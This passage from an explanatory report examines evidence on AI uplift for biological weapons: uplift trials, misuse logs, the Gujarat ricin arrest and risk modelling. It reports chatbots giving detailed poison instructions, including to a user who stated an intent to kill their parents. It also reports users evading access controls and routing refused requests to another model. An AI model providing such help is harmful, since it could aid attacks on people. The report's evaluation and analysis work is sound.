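The critical failures that Anthropic reported give a better idea of how far the protocols were from working. Participants using the newer model failed an average of 4.3 of the 18 critical items, or about 24%. If all the items were equally difficult and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. The same calculation gives about 0.03% for the Opus 4.6 group. On these assumptions, a flawless protocol was more than 25 times as likely with the newer model, but the chance was still below 1%.

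Real errors are not independent and some items are harder than others, so these figures are not estimates of what would happen in practice. But they show how quickly the chance of a flawless protocol could rise as the average number of failures falls. At Anthropic's cut-off of 1.8 failures, that chance would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. A model that cut the average from 4.3 failures to 1.8 would make a flawless protocol about 20 times as likely, although the rise in the overall score might look modest.

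The AI may also have helped participants without getting them to a complete protocol. They had to stop after 16 hours, and a plan with two critical mistakes may be useful to someone who can find and correct them. However, Anthropic cautions that there would be a large gap between even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out.

### Amazon's trial, and who sets the standard

In a much larger trial of an unreleased model, Amazon had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field.

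One group planned with only the internet, and another planned with the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on one day and used it to revise the plan on another. Technical and security specialists graded the plans blind. Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if some measure of quality showed a statistically significant rise of at least a tenth of its scale in both new and revised plans.

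Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model and reports that it no longer exceeded the limits in a follow-up test. The negative result for biology is more informative than RAND's because the groups were far larger, but it doesn't show that the model gave no help. The specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology conversations they assessed.

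The rule can also miss large relative improvements in plans that are very unlikely to work. On the lowest of the specialists' average ratings, the biology plans made with the model had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon. A rise from 2% to 7% would more than triple the chance but would be only five percentage points, half of what the rule requires. Anthropic's protocols show that the chance of success can rise by a large ratio and still be tiny, and such a rise might not count under Amazon's rule for that reason. Readers need the actual scores of both groups to judge either kind of claim.

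The people who revised their plans with the model also had an extra day to work, and no group had an extra day without it, so any improvement could have come partly from the additional time. The extra time would tend to exaggerate the model's effect, so it doesn't explain why Gupta and colleagues found so little uplift in biology.

In trials like these, the company chooses the task, the participants, the version of the model and the size of effect that counts, and decides what to publish. Blind or outside graders can prevent favouritism in the marking, but they don't affect those choices, which could bias the result in either direction. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to set a high threshold for uplift, while a cautious one may remove the model's refusals and report its best performance, as Anthropic did.

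The choice of standard matters more when a result is close. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's biological and chemical risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to run more evaluations with human participants, develop new tests with outside groups, and conduct independent risk assessments.

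## What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The largest test of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet.

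### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

Active Site chose five harmless stand-in tasks. The warm-up was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA correctly, and produce a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The fifth was to measure how much of a genetic molecule a sample contained.

In some ways these tasks were easier than the real thing. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one working procedure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, adds that the stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to build than a familiar one that causes disease. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants had a deadline and couldn't ask anyone for help.

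Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some of the science. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task and left them to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

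Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups. The chatbot group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other group could use the internet, but chatbots and AI search summaries were blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use chatbots. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had publicly registered its main measure of success before the trial began. Four people in the internet group later admitted to occasionally using AI for study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

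The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several AI companies, was one of the trial's three funders, and AI company staff advised on the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, and blind assessment made it hard for anyone to bias the results. The advisory board that approved publication included Jens Kuhn, who also reviewed the newspaper's transcripts, and Kathleen Vogel, who has studied the craft skills missing from published protocols.

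### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Of the 77 novices with chatbots, 4 (5.2%) finished, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. The risk ratio, which here is the chance of finishing with a chatbot divided by the chance without one, was 0.79. Taken at face value, this means chatbot users were about a fifth less likely to finish. But if two more of them had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and chatbots would have appeared to help.

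The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the trial. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, those limits correspond to rates of roughly 1.6% and 17% with chatbots. The result is compatible with chatbots considerably lowering a novice's chances, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

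Hong and colleagues tested only whether the chatbot group did better, and they report a P value of 0.759. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to chatbots about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that they helped people finish all three tasks, but, like OpenAI's planning trial, it may have been too small to detect a real effect.

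A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. From pilot tests, Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would have required more than 300 people per group.

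So the trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The result still surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish.

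The virologists, who know this kind of work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's experience that specialists forget how much they know that beginners don't. But with only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks.

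| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The chatbot group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse at completing all three. Judging by the percentages, about 14 people with chatbots produced the virus, compared with nine without. But only four of the 14 also succeeded at the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. With numbers this small, the overall result could easily have gone the other way.

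The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 53 of the 77 chatbot users succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 others. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of chatbot users and 63% of the others succeeded, and the P value was 0.025. Chatbot users also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

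This is reasonable evidence that chatbots helped with cell culture, but it is weaker than a P value of 0.025 suggests. Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four individual tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If chatbots made no difference to any of the four tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The lower P value also comes from people who kept attending, and random assignment does not guarantee that the people who stayed were similar across the groups.

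More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot, although biologists usually pass on this skill in person. In the dispute over tacit knowledge, this result counts against the idea that every such skill takes years or requires a mentor.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with chatbots would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For a task that 20% of people complete without chatbots, the 1.4 estimate implies a success rate of 28% with them, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that chatbots helped at all was 85.5%.

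The upper limit happens to match that of the earlier interval, but the earlier one is for completing all three core tasks and the new one is for a single task. Hong and colleagues ran the combined analysis after the trial, and it uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. That is sensible if chatbots help about equally with every task, but less informative if they are good at explaining cell culture and bad at working with DNA sequences, which is roughly what the participants' conversations suggest.

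Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The chatbot group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of the DNA task. (Active Site's plain-language account gives the count as 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people appear at every step of a task and must complete each step before the next. A group that gets an early lead therefore tends to keep it. A separate model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people get further.

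Getting further may matter for someone with more than eight weeks, because they would have less left to learn. It matters less if everyone gets stuck at the same critical step. Hong and colleagues also registered one partial goal for each task in advance, and the chatbot group did better on all of these except the one for virus production.

### How the novices used the chatbots

People in the chatbot group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the chatbots. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

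Between the second week and the eighth, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the chatbot users probably lost confidence because of the chatbots' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work.

Participants who used chatbots more did not do clearly better at cell culture. The extra advice may have helped little, or people who were struggling may have asked for more of it. Hong and colleagues also found that prior experience of biology made no clear difference to how much chatbots helped with cell culture. This does not support the suggestion that people with some training gain the most, but it is a weak test because nobody in the trial had much experience.

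The trial could overstate or understate what novices would achieve outside a study. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help from a chatbot, and that other developers may take months to build useful tools around a new model. A patient user with such tools might do better than the participants did. But most people who use a public chatbot face its safeguards, don't have a stocked laboratory, and aren't paid to take part.

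Benchmarks and planning trials had suggested much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the same models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering biology questions correctly. In a laboratory, a novice also has to act on the answer, notice whether it worked, and describe the problem well enough to get a useful reply.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed this trial's DNA task in November 2026. After checking the laboratory notebooks, they reduced the number of chatbot users with a workable plan from an apparent 56 to 29. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 had requested materials, but only 33 used a correct combination of pieces in their final attempt, and four of those joined the pieces by an unsuitable method. Twelve of the remaining 29 (41%) succeeded.

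The 41% is an upper estimate, because it covers only people who had already gotten an earlier step right, and the rest of the group might have done worse even with a workable plan. It also doesn't measure uplift, because all of these people had chatbots. About 14 people in the internet group succeeded at the same task. If 34 people in that group had used a workable plan, their success rate at the bench would also have been 41%. If only 20 had, it would have been 70%. A comparison would require doing the notebook count for both groups. Even then, the people compared might differ in other ways, because random assignment made the original groups of 77 and 76 comparable, but not the members of each group who passed a particular step.

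The recount is more useful for estimating what better advice might have achieved. Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the chatbot group, compared with the actual 16%. The 31 people who used an unworkable plan may have been less capable at the bench. If only 20% of them had succeeded with a workable plan, the total would be about 18 people, or 23%. Either result would be a substantial improvement on one task, but the participants would still have needed to produce the virus, which 82% of the chatbot group failed to do.

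The models of mid-2025 made mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the older models also handled poorly written questions much less well. This second difference may matter more for novices, because they often don't know what information to include, and a model that can answer a poorly written question well partly makes up for their inexperience.

They infer that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but they tested the models' answers, not people using the models. In the planning trials, novices often did worse than the best chatbot by itself, so novices might not benefit from all of the improvement in the answers.

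The two research teams were connected, since staff from SecureBio and RAND had helped with the original trial. SecureBio also has a position to defend, because Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience. The notebook count is still a sound correction, because it measures what people used rather than what they had asked for.

### Smaller trials

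*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pilot study that preceded Active Site's trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common three-day procedure there with harmless material. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

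Three of the five chatbot users completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have produced a split at least this favourable to it about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five chatbot users had succeeded. The internet group's total is unclear, because the paper describes one success on each attempt but gives the total as three. In a group of five, miscounting one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

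Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what people could do alone. The help may have narrowed the gap between the groups if people without ChatGPT got stuck more often.

The study's observations are more informative than its scores. An early version used a model that could handle video and speech, but its replies repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers called this the "red-button problem". It seemed to disappear when they switched to o1, but users then complained that reading the long, detailed replies slowed their work.

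Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure had been too easy, since most people could complete it without AI, at least with some help, which left little room for a chatbot to improve the results. In Active Site's study, so few people in either group finished that there was hardly anything to compare. A good stand-in task must be neither too easy nor too hard, and it must be safe yet similar enough to the dangerous work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. More people then provide evidence about the later segments, and researchers can see where a chatbot helped.

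They also argue that trials like this should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on recording in detail what people do. The notebook recount supports keeping detailed records, because it explained failures that had looked like clumsiness from the success rates alone. But detailed records of ten people can't show whether chatbots raise a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points or 50, which a government would want to know when deciding how strictly to regulate chatbots.

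Anthropic has also run a laboratory trial. Gupta and colleagues list it in a table of earlier research as a 2025 study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. With so few participants, only a very large effect would have been visible.

### Newer models and more experienced people

These three are the only controlled laboratory trials in the table that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, and none of them used a model released that year. Reflection, an AI company, has begun to fill this gap. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes early-stage laboratory trials. In the company's completed trial, participants only planned on paper, ten with Reflection's model and ten with a competitor's, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Nobody planned without a chatbot, so the trial did not measure how much either model helped compared with internet search.

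There appears to be no published trial of whether chatbots help experienced biologists in the laboratory, although several experts thought that experienced people were the greater worry. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit and that research on new designs needs more careful oversight. Success would also be harder to measure, because experts can already carry out many standard procedures. Researchers would need to give them something new, and it is difficult to define success in advance for a problem that nobody has solved.

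Other evidence about trained scientists doesn't settle the question. In December 2025 OpenAI published work in which its model improved an existing laboratory procedure, but this tested the model's ideas and didn't compare people with and without it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That report covers ordinary research, in which scientists can ask colleagues for the kind of advice a lone attacker might want from a chatbot.

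Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. This one needed the focused work of four people for more than a year. AI companies released four leading models during the trial, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between. It accepts that this schedule would be too slow for a model that its developer can't withdraw or restrict after release.

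After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the chatbot group would complete all three core tasks. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures began with an unworkable plan.

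## What is known about real users

Companies that run public chatbots usually keep copies of users' conversations, known as logs. These logs are evidence of whether people outside a study try to get help with biological weapons. Laboratory trials don't measure this, because researchers choose the tasks that participants attempt.

A log normally contains the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and some details about the account. The company can therefore be sure that a conversation is authentic, and specialists can judge whether the replies were correct. But the log doesn't record what the user does outside the chat, so it seldom shows whether the user was serious, followed the instructions, or already had the same information from a book.

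### Hundreds of requests to ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. There were hundreds of them worldwide, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), a summary on the technology website Gizmodo. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. A poison can kill, but it doesn't spread from person to person, so most of the requests were not for anything that could start an epidemic.

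Accounts of the investigation differ on the period it covered. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards. If "hundreds" meant 300, that would be about 100 users a month over a three-month summer, or about 25 a month over a year.

It is also unclear how many of these users got useful help. The Decoder reports that some received step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that hundreds asked and that ChatGPT provided detailed, workable answers, without limiting this to some users. The Journal's own wording, which Pearl quotes, supports the narrower version. Experts in biology and terrorism who reviewed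 the exchanges "judged some as deadly accurate", which doesn't specify how many.

OpenAI's own statements are the strongest evidence in this account. The company described what most of the requests were about, which in effect confirmed that it had found them. It also told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

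Much of the rest comes from current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. Employees are well placed to know whether a conversation took place. The claim about accuracy is weaker, because the newspaper got it from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who were describing other people's conclusions. Even an accurate answer may be incomplete or add nothing to the baseline.

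Some of the hundreds may have had no interest in poisoning anyone. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implied that they were real users, not testers, but testers and real users can be hard to tell apart in a log. GAO investigators who covertly tested ChatGPT and other chatbots in spring 2026 would have looked to the companies like people planning a bombing.

Pearl doubts that chatbots currently help attackers much, and suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous. One of Pearl's examples is a newspaper report that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, had asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for an attack. Pearl argues that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too. That may well be right, but a chat log can't confirm it, because it records only the source the user chose, not the others they could have used.

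### GPT-5's rating and the banned accounts

The requests increased after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI had internally rated its new model, GPT-5, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

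The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to lower the rating, though it looks bad for the company. The rating describes what a model could help someone do, whereas a surge of requests is evidence of what people want. OpenAI could have had new test results that justified the change. The problematic answers are more relevant than the number of requests because they bear directly on what the model could do. The important question is whether OpenAI took them into account, and The Decoder gives no reason for the downgrade. The worry about refusals is reasonable in itself, since much of biology is dual-use.

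OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it judges that they pose a credible real-world danger. No federal law required it to report the users.

A company that reported every flagged user would swamp the police with false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning to poison someone. The company's monitoring flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others. That is about 1,000 harmless people, or roughly 11 in 12 of all flagged users. The number of flagged users is therefore a poor estimate of the number of would-be attackers.

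Reporting only the most credible threats reduces the problem, but someone at the company then has to judge credibility from a conversation. One case from early 2026 should have been among the easier ones to judge. *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that a user asked ChatGPT how to make a poison, said it was for killing their parents, and received detailed instructions. The user may have been joking or testing the chatbot. Police could have tried to find out, but OpenAI had little evidence beyond the messages. If The Decoder is right that OpenAI reported none of the incidents, the company either did not consider this threat credible or failed to assess it properly.

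Closing an account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what that person asked next, and since it had not told the police, probably nobody else was looking. The investigation therefore provides a count of people who asked, but almost no information about what any of them did afterwards.

In June 2026 members of Congress introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to CybersecAsia, it would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days. A lot would depend on whether a worrying conversation with one user counts as an incident.

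### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases from the company's own logs, alongside cases of cyberattacks, fraud and conventional weapons. As far as the company knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The users in the five cases were working scientists who had got round Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm.

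| Case | What Claude helped with, or was asked to | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application, and later the editing of research write-ups | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| 2 | Study plans, data analysis, choice of experiments and editing, over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | An entire grant application, drafted in about an hour | Let it through |
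| 4 | A research database and software for designing molecules | Let most of it through |
| 5 | Design work on a computer, and quarterly progress reports | Let most of it through |

The filters let through most of the work in the last two cases by design. Anthropic built them to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were trained researchers working on new compounds. The company concluded that a filter can't block harmful uses of such work without also blocking beneficial ones. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, a form of tiered access.

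These logs are better evidence about skilled users than any planning or laboratory trial, because the scientists were doing their own work and some kept at it for weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help in the second case was limited and mainly clerical, but it had no comparison with what the researcher would have done without Claude. "Clerical" is an odd word for help with designing studies and deciding which experiments to do first. The description may still be fair if the researcher would have thought of Claude's suggestions anyway, which is hard to tell from the messages. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its filters work.

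The third case gives a better idea of speed. Claude wrote the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan for a grant application in about an hour, and a scientist would normally need far longer. But it isn't clear from the published account whether anyone funded the project or started the work.

Logs can contain clues about what users do offline. In the first case, Anthropic inferred from the write-ups that the research had gone beyond a proposal. In the second, it inferred from the labels on data that the group probably had physical samples. In a clearer example, from the report's section on conventional weapons, a group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had apparently failed. People whose work succeeds have less reason to come back with questions, so logs probably record failures more often than successes.

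### Whether the research was suspicious

Some people who read the report before its release were alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, an article for The New York Times, Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

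Both statements go further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the first case into a weapon. Anthropic was concerned partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought this concern proved little. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens in the report are a current public health problem in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement isn't either, since the US military pays for research on infectious diseases that threaten its own troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institution and its funding, and whether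 the country had an active programme.

The scientists' efforts to get round the restrictions are harder to explain away, but they too have an innocent explanation. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but also that scientists want the best tools available for their work and careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. Someone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including work on a vaccine, so hiding it is weak evidence of their purpose. The instruction in the fifth case to keep the progress reports deliberately vague is more suspicious, because vagueness wasn't needed to get access, though a scientist might be vague to protect an unpublished result from rivals.

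Anthropic also points out that users may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in a similar position today could describe a project honestly to a chatbot and still mislead anyone who read the log. Users who openly say they want to kill people are often unsophisticated, so monitoring that relies on stated intent will tend to find the less capable attackers.

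The five cases were a selection. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential but, as Gounder observes, did not say how many had that potential. It also gave no figure for comparable institutions in the United States or Europe, where many laboratories do dual-use research too, so readers can't tell whether these results are unusual for biologists' conversations.

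Anthropic's conclusion is narrower than the headlines. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely evade its access controls. The logs support this well. In the first case, the operator of the service the scientists used regained access within days of Anthropic's bans. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

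Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for finding and publishing the cases but stressed that it did both voluntarily. He objected that no federal policy required developers to have their models assessed for serious biological risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. A law that required only testing before release would not have obliged OpenAI to report dangerous users to the police.

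### The arrest in Gujarat

An Indian terrorism case comes closer to linking a chatbot with an actual attempt. On 7 November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor, and they also arrested two other men. Two days later, PTI's *Gujarat ATS nabs three consipiring to carry out terror attack* (2025) reported a senior officer's statement that the three had conspired to carry out an attack involving the poison ricin, and that the doctor had been carrying three pistols and ammunition. The New York Times, which dates the arrest to August, reported a lead investigator's claim that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches.

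OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, the doctor had asked for information already accessible online. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment. OpenAI was comparing ChatGPT's help with what the doctor could have found without it, but it cited public reports rather than his conversations, which would have shown what he asked and what ChatGPT answered. Perhaps OpenAI couldn't identify his account or didn't want to discuss evidence in a criminal case.

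It isn't clear how far the doctor got. An unnamed official told the Indian news site ThePrint that the doctor had started making the poison but had not finished (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*). Investigators were waiting for forensic tests of its purity and did not know how the men planned to use it. The same official said that the process "seemed to be perfect", but the poison was unfinished and the test results were not yet in.

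Even if the process was sound, the doctor could have learned it from several sources besides ChatGPT. He had medical training. A handler may also have given him instructions, since Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment that draws on public reporting, describes a directed terrorist cell with a cross-border chain of command. According to ThePrint, such poisons are also common in the literature of the group he allegedly worked for, a branch of Islamic State.

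To find out what ChatGPT added, investigators would need to establish which of these sources he used, and in what order. The public reports are consistent with ChatGPT having helped him a little or a lot. He may already have had full instructions from somewhere else and asked ChatGPT to explain one confusing term, which might have saved him an hour. Or he may have tried those instructions, failed, and got the process working with ChatGPT's advice, in which case its contribution could have been decisive.

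Later proceedings haven't made this any clearer. India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026 over an alleged plan to poison people in public places. *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), a summary by the state broadcaster News On AIR, doesn't mention AI. In August a special court refused the doctor bail, which is not a finding of guilt. According to Chavda's *અમદાવાદ* (2026) in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, the judge reasoned that a doctor must have known how dangerous the poison was, and that a home laboratory and unlicensed pistols showed malicious intent. The prosecutor argued that the doctor had planned mass killings in large cities.

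The judge's reported reasons and the prosecutor's arguments contain no mention of a chatbot. The investigator's claim to a newspaper is therefore the main public evidence that ChatGPT played any part. The claim could still be true, because a prosecutor can prove a conspiracy without proving where someone learned to make a poison. The evidence of intent was the pistols, the laboratory and the alleged contact with a handler, and most of that would not appear in a chatbot's log.

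### Who can see the whole record

Only the company that runs a chatbot can search all the conversations it has kept. It can count how many people asked about a subject, how often the chatbot refused, and how many users kept trying. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes or what its employees tell journalists, unless the company gives them access to its logs.

The numbers are hard to compare. Anthropic chose five cases to illustrate a problem, while the Journal reported hundreds of users who had come to someone's attention. These figures don't show that ChatGPT attracts many more dangerous users than Claude. A rising count could also reflect better monitoring, because a company that monitors its users more closely will find more to report.

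Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the scientists' identities, since it wasn't accusing them of anything and naming them could have exposed them to harm. But without their names, Koblentz, for example, can't look up their publications and funding, which is how he would try to judge their purpose. A government might be able to investigate those things but doesn't normally see the conversations. Anthropic says AI companies are gaining a view of real-world use that governments lack, and that it shared its findings from the first case with government authorities and other AI companies.

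Each company's records are incomplete too. Anthropic had no stored content for some of the traffic in the first case, and the service's developers had set up another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. Models that people download and run on their own computers are a bigger gap, because no company receives the conversations. Pearl thinks people who know where to look could get a version of today's strongest models with no safeguards in perhaps two years. If they ran it themselves, their questions would not appear in any company's count.

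## How experts turn test results into estimates of risk

Company logs show that some people ask chatbots about poisons and pathogens, and trials show how much chatbots help with parts of the work. Neither gives the risk of an attack, which also depends on how many people would try, how likely they would be to succeed with and without a chatbot, and how much harm they would do. In an invented example, chatbots double an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. That adds, on average, one successful attack a year if 100 people a year make a serious attempt, but only one every thousand years if one person tries every ten years. An uplift trial would give the same result in both cases.

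### A model with six inputs

Righetti attempts this calculation in his GovAI study for one kind of attack, in which one to five people acting on their own make a contagious virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose very small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. Because his model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on total biological risk.

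He multiplies six numbers. The first is how many people have the education and money to make an attempt. The next three are the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage the practical side without getting caught, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic and the number of people it would kill.

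The evidence for these inputs is uneven. Statistics on degrees and wealth give a fair idea of the number of people, and natural epidemics give some idea of the deaths. The laboratory success rate is much less certain. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

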